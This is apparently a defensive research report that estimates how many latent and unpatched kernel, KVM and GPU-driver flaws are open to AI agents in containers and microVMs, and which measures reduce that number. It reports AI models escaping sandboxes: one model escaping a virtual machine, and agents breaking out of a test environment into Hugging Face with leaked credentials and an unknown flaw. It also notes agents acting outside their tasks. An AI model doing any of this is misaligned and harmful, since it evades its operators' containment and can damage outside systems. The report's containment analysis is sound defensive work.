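The earlier kernel figures imply about 360 to 870 serious flaws, which is 5.6% of the estimated 6,400 to 15,600 latent ones. OpenAI found 948 in a single search, so either the kernel has more latent flaws than estimated or a larger share of them is serious. However, the two counts define "serious" differently. Alsawaf asked whether a flaw justified an emergency update, while OpenAI required a working exploit. OpenAI's test is more relevant for code that already runs on the machine. Radar Digital reports that the test used virtual machines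 with a standard Linux distribution and the usual protections turned on.

How many such flaws remain depends on what share the October search found. A search in July with GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 for about $514,000. Nearly all of the 948 must already have been in the kernel by then, because developers could hardly have added hundreds of serious flaws in three months. The July search therefore found less than a fifth of the flaws present. The October search had a better model and more than twice the budget, but it could have missed as large a share. If it found 90% of the flaws, about 105 were left. If it found half, 948 were left, and if it found a quarter, about 2,840 were left.

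### Settings and reachability

No single host is exposed to every flaw. Of the seven flaws in KVM and host networking, five affected AMD hosts with nested virtualization on. Only one, PwnEscape, affected AMD hosts that had nested virtualization off and used hardware memory translation. These proportions are based on very few flaws, several of them in the same part of KVM.

For containers, the kernel figures already account for many CVEs being minor. OpenAI's 948 flaws all worked on a standard system, so discounting again for severity would make the estimate too low.

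The last factor is the effect of the container's own restrictions. Andronchik and Lokhmakov reached 11 of the 14 kernel features they tested (79%) from an unfiltered container. That is more of an upper limit than an average, because past exploits had used all 14, and a feature that can be reached can't always be exploited. No study gives the share for a well-restricted container, so the estimate below uses guesses of 5% for the low case and 20% for the middle one.

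| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation time | 14 days | 70 days | 180 days |
| Share of kernel flaws usable from a container | 5% | 20% | 79% |
| **Container with a GPU:** known flaws open | 0.8 | 9 | 72 |
| **Container:** latent kernel flaws after October's search | 5 | 190 | 2,200 |
| Share of KVM and networking flaws usable from a guest | 1/7 | 1/7 | 5/7 |
| **MicroVM without a GPU:** known flaws open | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
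| **MicroVM:** latent KVM and networking flaws at the start of 2026 | 1 | 5 | 26 |

For microVMs, the low case starts from 7 latent flaws and the other two start from 37. For containers, the three cases start from the 105, 948 and 2,840 kernel flaws that OpenAI's search may have left undiscovered.

In the middle case, a container exposes nearly 40 times as many latent flaws as a microVM. The ranges overlap, however, so a container is not necessarily more exposed than a microVM. For example, a tightly restricted container on a heavily searched kernel could have fewer usable flaws than a microVM on a host with nested virtualization enabled.

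The low figure for microVMs is hard to defend. It is based on an assumption that about seven flaws were latent when the year began, but researchers had published seven by November. If the figure were right, researchers would have found nearly all the latent flaws within a year, while search tools were still improving.

The low figure for containers is also too small, because it covers only the kernel. Nobody can date the flaws in Nvidia's closed code, but bugs in the kernel's own GPU drivers lasted 1.4 years on average. If Nvidia's flaws last as long, eight serious ones a year would add about 11 latent flaws for any container with a GPU. The addition would hardly matter in the middle and high cases.

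If flaws occurred independently and hosts averaged one flaw each, about 37% of hosts would have none. With an average of five, less than 1% would have none.

### Layers that fail together

It is tempting to multiply the chances that each layer fails. Suppose that code has to get through two layers, and that each has an open flaw 10% of the time. If the flaws are independent, both layers are open 10% × 10%, or 1%, of the time. If a single kernel flaw opens both, the figure is up to 10%. In general:

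chance that both are open = chance that A is open × chance that B is open when A is

The last term would be 10% if the layers were independent and 100% if they always failed together. At 50%, both layers would be open 5% of the time, five times the 1% expected if they were independent.

The layers around a model can fail together. KVM, the host's networking code and the GPU driver all run in one kernel, so an attacker who controls that kernel can ignore the restrictions on the microVM engine. An operator who installs every update in the same monthly window also leaves flaws open in all the layers during the same weeks. A model that is good enough at finding flaws may breach even layers with no code in common.

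An attacker sometimes needs a flaw in only one of several components. On a host that runs GPU containers, a flaw in the kernel, the driver or the Container Toolkit can give an attacker control of the machine. If each had a usable flaw 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would have a usable flaw 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Adding a privileged component therefore increases the exposure, unlike adding a separate barrier, which reduces it.

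Nobody seems to have measured how often the layers around AI agents fail together. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products directly, but left their six measurements separate because operators have different priorities.

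### Evidence from AI models

Three pieces of evidence show that models can use flaws like these:

- **Containers:** Capable models found and exploited known kinds of weakness in SandboxEscapeBench, a set of container tests that the UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, developed, according to Rashidi.
- **Virtual machines:** In August 2026, Trail of Bits reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber had escaped from an ordinary virtual machine but had only crashed the host when it faced Firecracker.
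- **A real incident:** In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face.

SandboxEscapeBench uses planted weaknesses, so it measures skill at exploiting them, not how common such weaknesses are. The virtual machine results fit the lower estimates for microVMs, but they come from one researcher's machine, and the model might have escaped Firecracker with more time.

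The estimate does not subtract flaws that are too difficult to exploit. These results make that choice easier to justify, as do OpenAI's 948 kernel flaws, each of which came with a working exploit at an average cost of $1,279.

### RAND's work on model weights

The best-known published assessment of AI datacenter security, RAND (2024), lists 38 ways an attacker might steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that contain its abilities. Only four of the 38 are in the category for running unauthorized code, one of nine, which covers known flaws and zero-days. A generous count of methods that exploit software flaws would add four from other categories, such as those targeting login systems and machine-learning software. The other 30 include stolen passwords, wrong settings, compromised suppliers, bribery and break-ins.

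RAND asked experts to rate each attack method from 1 to 5 for five levels of attacker, from the least capable to well-funded state operations. A rating reflects how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND did not estimate the number of flaws. It interviewed 32 experts, most of whom commented on fewer than half of the methods, and describes the ratings as rough averages of their opinions.

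The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but one of their sharpest disagreements was over "direct access to zero-days at scale," meaning a large supply of unknown flaws. OpenAI's October search suggests that anyone with a comparable model and about a million dollars could now get such a supply, though OpenAI had not released the model it used. RAND had warned that its ratings described 2024 and that some methods could become much easier.

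Stealing weights is also a different task from leaving a host. RAND assumes that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice. Sending a message or reaching another machine would require moving far less data, so a defense against weight theft might not stop a model from doing either.

RAND used its ratings to define five security levels, each meant to withstand one level of attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a draft datacenter standard for the highest level, which aims to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the know-how behind AI systems and lists 44 methods of theft. Someone can reveal part of that know-how in a short conversation, which patching would not prevent.

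### Stolen credentials and permitted connections

RAND's list supports the objection that this estimate, by counting flaws, measures the less important part of the problem. Attackers often do not need a flaw in a kernel or hypervisor, because they can log in with someone else's password or use a connection the operator has allowed.

The July incident is good evidence for this view because none of the layers in the estimate had to fail. OpenAI found that its agents had used credentials that other organizations had exposed publicly. *Die VM hält den Agenten nicht auf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the test environment had only one way out, an internal service for downloading software packages.

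Other research suggests that operators often make mistakes in the rules they set for agents. Rashidi describes a study that found ways around 69% to 99% of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands, depending on the kind of workaround. Another study found that agents took harmless actions outside their assigned task at rates of up to 17.1%. An agent with unnecessary rights could therefore cause trouble without trying to escape.

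The objection is probably right for an agent with accounts and network access. It is weaker for sandboxed code with no credentials or connections, which can get out only through a flaw or a wrong setting. The virtual machine tests show that some models can find one.

The two risks also overlap. In the July incident, the package service was a permitted connection, but the agents got through it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. An estimate for a particular sandbox should therefore include every service the sandbox is allowed to contact. If one such service had two serious flaws a year and its operator took an average of 70 days to install the fixes, it would add about 0.4 known open flaws, as many as the whole microVM host has in the middle case.

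## Measures that reduce the exploitable surface

The estimate depends on the rate at which developers introduce flaws, flaw lifetime, patch latency, and reachability (the share of flaws that code in a given position can exploit). Operators have the most control over patch latency and reachability. The other two depend mainly on the people who write and test the software.

### Less code within reach

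An operator can leave out a component, turn off a feature or block the system calls that lead to it. The flaws stay in the code, but a sandboxed program can no longer reach them.

*MultiK* (2019) measured this effect for one version of the Linux kernel. Of that version's 72 CVEs, only 23 were in the kernel the researchers built, partly because they loaded no optional modules. They then cut the kernel down to what a single application needed. Cutting individual functions or smaller blocks of code removed about 20 of the 23 flaws on average, and a coarser cut based on system calls removed 17. That left 12% to 26% of the flaws, so the estimate's middle guess of 20% for a container looks reasonable. But the researchers knew which application would run. An agent that writes its own programs needs a wider range of kernel features, and a filter that blocks too much will break some of those programs.

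Restricting access to devices also reduces the exploitable surface. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 268 device entries inside a container and 15 inside gVisor. The container product had no system call filter, but its device rules blocked 21 of the 25 devices they tried to open.

Turning off nested virtualization would prevent exploitation of four of the five 2026 flaws in KVM and host networking that affect AMD hosts, provided the host translates memory in hardware. This has no drawback unless guests need to run their own virtual machines. In the main test, it would lower one product's count of reachable risky features only from 12 to 11, because the count gives every feature the same weight, however many flaws it contains. *NecoFuzz* (2025) describes a fuzzer built for nested virtualization code, which found two bugs in KVM, three in Xen and at least one in VirtualBox. Only two of these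 bugs received CVE numbers.

A sandbox without a GPU avoids both Nvidia's driver and its Container Toolkit. Scripts that only need answers from a model can request them over the network from a separate GPU server, but the sandbox can then reach the software that answers those requests.

### Memory-safe languages

The compiler for Rust, a memory-safe language, rejects most code that could misuse memory. This lowers the rate at which developers introduce flaws.

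*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust have had one, or 0.2 per million, and Google fixed it before release. A rate based on one flaw is uncertain, but even if the expected number were five or six, the density would only be about 1 per million lines. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to search it, though that is unlikely to explain a thousandfold gap.

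About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers take over some of the compiler's checks so they can control hardware or call C code. If these roughly 200,000 lines had flaws at the same rate as C code, they would contain about 200 flaws. Vander Stoep suggests that the real number is far lower because most of Rust's checks still apply in these sections and reviewers look at them more carefully.

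The sandbox engines Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor have both had memory errors that threatened the host, despite being written in Rust. Memory safety also doesn't prevent logic errors. The container runtime runc has had 13 recorded escapes even though it is written in Go, which also prevents most memory errors.

Writing new code in Rust may save work. At Google, Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and developers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Most of the work is in replacing old code. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) counts just over 90,000 lines of Rust in the Linux kernel, or about 0.2% of its code.

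Introducing fewer flaws would reduce the number of latent flaws slowly. If kernel developers halved the rate at which they introduce flaws, and hidden flaws were discovered at a steady pace after 5.1 years on average, the number of latent flaws would fall by about 9% in the first year and 31% within five years.

### Formal verification

Formal verification proves mathematically that code meets a precise specification. It can nearly eliminate the flaws it covers. The proof does not cover behavior outside the specification, and it may not hold if one of its assumptions is false.

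| System | What researchers established | What they left out or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, a small operating system kernel | The C code does what its specification says; for some setups, the compiled code does too, and programs stay isolated | Boot code, assembly code, correct hardware, leaks through timing |
| AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine | The core operations on virtual machines are correct, and guests' data stay private and unaltered | PCI devices, part of the interrupt handling, a correct Rust compiler and hardware |
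| Protected KVM, Android's hypervisor | Tests agree with a specification, but there is no full proof | Devices, the interrupt controller, leaks through timing |
| xv6, a teaching kernel | The compiled kernel keeps its own rules on a detailed model of the hardware | Leaks between programs, a guarantee that programs make progress |

The seL4 project reports no functional defects in its 10,000 lines of verified code since it completed the proof in 2009. If that record covered only security flaws, it would be weak evidence that verification prevents defects, because 10,000 lines would have only two or three CVEs at the Linux kernel's density of 244 per million lines. seL4's unverified configurations are a better comparison, and people have found defects in those, including in the support for multiple processor cores and for virtualization on Intel processors. An AI server normally needs multiple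 cores and often virtualization.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code for Arm processors and 1,200 lines of boot code outside the proof. The proof also assumes that devices which access memory directly are absent or behave correctly. A GPU is such a device, so its driver would have to be verified as well, or the guarantee would not carry over.

AWS has put a verified component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, into commercial use. It sits beneath the rest of AWS's hypervisor and controls all access to guests' memory, so a flaw elsewhere in the hypervisor should not expose a guest's data. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs, and Chong, Dockins and colleagues reported about 330,000 in 2026.

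AWS has formally verified one component of its Nitro hypervisor, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The proofs cover only the operations that start, run and stop virtual machines, and do not yet cover the management of PCI devices, which include most datacenter GPUs. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, which is too broad a claim given these limits. The engine runs only on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processors, and AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs but has not yet done so.

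In *Ghost in the Android Shell*, Memarian, Simner and colleagues (2025) used a less labor-intensive method to check protected KVM, the hypervisor that isolates Android's kernel and its virtual machines from each other. Protected KVM runs only on 64-bit Arm processors, according to Android's *AVF architecture*. The researchers wrote a specification as an ordinary C program that checks the hypervisor's behavior during tests. The work took about one person-year, compared with roughly 30 for the hypervisor itself, and uncovered five bugs. They found four while reading the code to write the specification, and only one by running the checks.

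Protected KVM also holds a high-level security certificate. According to Google's *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software*, the evaluation included the most demanding grade of vulnerability analysis and penetration testing. This is evidence that skilled people failed to break it, but it does not prove that the software is secure. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (Katsura, Memarian and Sewell, June 2026) reported four more substantial bugs in a recent version. An AI agent found them using the same kind of specification, with less than a month of human work, and every bug it called serious was real.

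AI is also reducing the effort needed for full proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6 in 102 days with AI agents. The kernel has 6,657 lines, was not designed for verification and handles several cores at once. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, but nobody had to read it because a separate program checks it. It starts from the compiled files, so it does not depend on a correct compiler. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, or about 1,650 per million lines, though not all were necessarily security flaws.

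At the same pace per line, the Linux kernel's 40 million lines would take about 1,700 years. That estimate is too high, because much of the 102 days went into building the method, and more agents could work in parallel. A small component that protects memory, as in AWS's design, is still a much more realistic target than Linux.

### Faster installation of fixes

Live patching reduces patch latency because it avoids the wait for a restart. In *Ksplice*, Kaashoek and Arnold (2010) tested one such system on 64 Linux security patches from 2005 to 2008. The system could apply 56 of them (88%) without new code, and the other eight needed about 17 new lines each.

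Commercial services have narrower limits. According to AWS's *Kernel Live Patching on AL2023*, live patches are available at no extra cost, but only for three months after each kernel version is released, so operators still have to restart several times a year. AWS also warns that some fixes can't be applied live. For an older version of its Linux distribution, AWS says live security patches generally covered flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more. Whether a flaw meets such a threshold depends heavily on who scores it. CVE-2026-99312, for example, would have fallen below it under Red Hat's preliminary score.

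Fixes that need a restart can account for most of the average patch delay. If an operator applied 88% of fixes live after three days and the other 12% by restarting after 70 days, the mean delay would be 11 days, and the fixes that needed a restart would account for about three-quarters of it.

Live update, a newer technique, could shorten the longest patch delays. The host pauses its virtual machines, starts a new kernel without going through the firmware, and resumes the virtual machines from memory left in place. Attached devices can keep working in the meantime. Tatashin (2025), in *Live Update Orchestrator*, dates the main component to Linux 6.19 and lists support for passing devices through to guests as future work. Graf, Matlack and colleagues (2026), in *Live Update MC*, want GPUs to keep running during an update, which would make it much easier to patch the hosts of long training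 runs. They describe support in the standard kernel as "still in its infancy".

Other software needs ordinary updates, and the easiest improvement is often to stop pinning old versions. The microVM product with the 471-day-old engine lacked two fixes for serious flaws, which added up to 97 flaw-days. With automatic updates that arrived within 14 days, the total would have been at most 21. An operator can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few machines first.

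Early notice lets large operators and software distributors prepare before a flaw becomes public. Vendors had the runc fixes 20 days before publication, and DigitalOcean had patched its whole fleet by the day after CVE-2026-99312 was published. The objection is that everyone else stays exposed. A small AI company that runs its own servers rarely gets early notice, and if the notice period delays publication, the company gets the fix later than it otherwise would.

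How much this matters depends on whether someone else finds or leaks the flaw in the meantime. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else independently finds it within 20 days is 0.3%. At 20% a year, the top of the range in *Taking Stock*, the chance is 1.2%. Both figures are probably too low for the Linux kernel. A long notice period is easier to defend for closed firmware than for open code that many people search for flaws, where a few days may be the longest safe period.

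### Firmware checks and management networks

Many servers check their firmware at startup. Code that nobody can alter verifies the digital signature on the first piece of firmware, which then verifies the next. An attacker who changes the firmware should therefore lose control when the machine restarts.

These checks can keep a temporary break-in from becoming permanent, but they leave all four terms of the estimate unchanged. A signature shows who made the firmware but not whether it contains flaws, so a genuine old version with a known flaw may pass unless the check also rejects old versions. The check can also be faulty, as Supermicro's three rounds of repairs showed.

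Putting baseboard management controllers (BMCs) on a separate management network limits which machines can reach them over the network, but requires additional network equipment or careful configuration. Operators can also protect the internal connection between a server and its BMC by not giving agents administrator rights on physical hosts.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the host can't read it. Cloud customers use it when they do not want to trust the cloud company. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) tested a model of AMD's version against 14 properties on confidentiality, seven on integrity and three on availability. The model is based on public specifications and reference code, so the results do not rule out errors in AMD's chips and firmware.

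This protection does little to contain a model, because it defends a guest from its host. *VIA* (2021), for example, looked for bugs that a malicious host could use against a protected guest, and found several in the guest's device drivers. A model that tries to leave its host would instead attack the host from a guest, which still communicates with KVM and the host's networking code and can still reach flaws there.

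Encryption would still limit the harm from some escapes. An attacker who read a host's memory, as Terra Security's team did at DigitalOcean, should find other protected guests' data unreadable. But encryption can also hinder AI safety, because an operator who can't read a guest's memory has fewer ways to monitor the agent running inside it.

### Repairs written by AI

AI models can both find flaws and write fixes, which could shorten the stage between report and fix. That stage has become a bottleneck, as the backlog of Anthropic's reports shows. Someone still has to review, release and install even a perfect patch.

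Success rates for AI-written patches are hard to interpret unless success is defined. A patch can stop the original crash but leave a related flaw open, as several human-written fixes for runc and the Container Toolkit did. It can also create a new flaw, as the 2022 fix that introduced CVE-2026-99312 did. Tests that only repeat the original attack would count most such patches as correct.

By a rough calculation, even a small increase in the chance of adding new flaws can cancel the benefit of faster repair. Cutting the time that a known flaw stays open from 70 days to 14 saves 56 flaw-days, while a new kernel flaw that stays hidden for 5.1 years adds about 1,860. Faster repair would therefore increase total flaw-days if it raised the chance of adding a similar flaw by more than 3 percentage points. This treats all flaw-days as equally dangerous, but a published flaw is much easier to attack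 than a hidden one, so the acceptable error rate is probably higher.

Better checking of patches reduces the risk. With a specification like the one for protected KVM, developers can test each new patch against the intended behavior of the whole component. For verified code, the proof checker will reject a proof that no longer fits the changed program, whoever wrote the patch. Most of the code in Linux and Nvidia's driver has no such specification, so people still have to judge whether a patch is right.

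### The estimate with these measures applied

The next table shows the effect of live patching, removing the GPU, and the nested virtualization setting on the middle case of the estimate. It is based on three assumptions: kernel fixes take a mean of 11 days with live patching, other fixes still take 70 days unless the table lists a different time, and half of the serious flaws in runc and the Container Toolkit are in the Toolkit.

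| Setup | Known flaws open | Latent flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Container with a GPU | 9 | 190 |
| The same, with live patching | 3.3 | 190 |
| Container without a GPU, with live patching | 1.4 | 190 |
| MicroVM without a GPU, nested virtualization on | 1.2 | 26 |
| MicroVM without a GPU, nested virtualization off | 0.4 | 5 |
| The same, with live patching and engine updates within 14 days | 0.07 | 5 |

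For containers, the table counts only latent flaws in the kernel, so it omits the roughly 11 latent driver flaws that removing the GPU would also make unreachable. The microVM figures are based on seven flaws found in one year and could easily be several times too low.

Live patching cuts the known flaws in a GPU container by almost two-thirds, but it can't affect unreported ones. Moving a script into a microVM with nested virtualization off reduces both kinds using existing technology. An operator who has done all this still has about five latent flaws per host in the middle case. If a search found 80% of them and developers fixed those without introducing new ones, one would remain on average.
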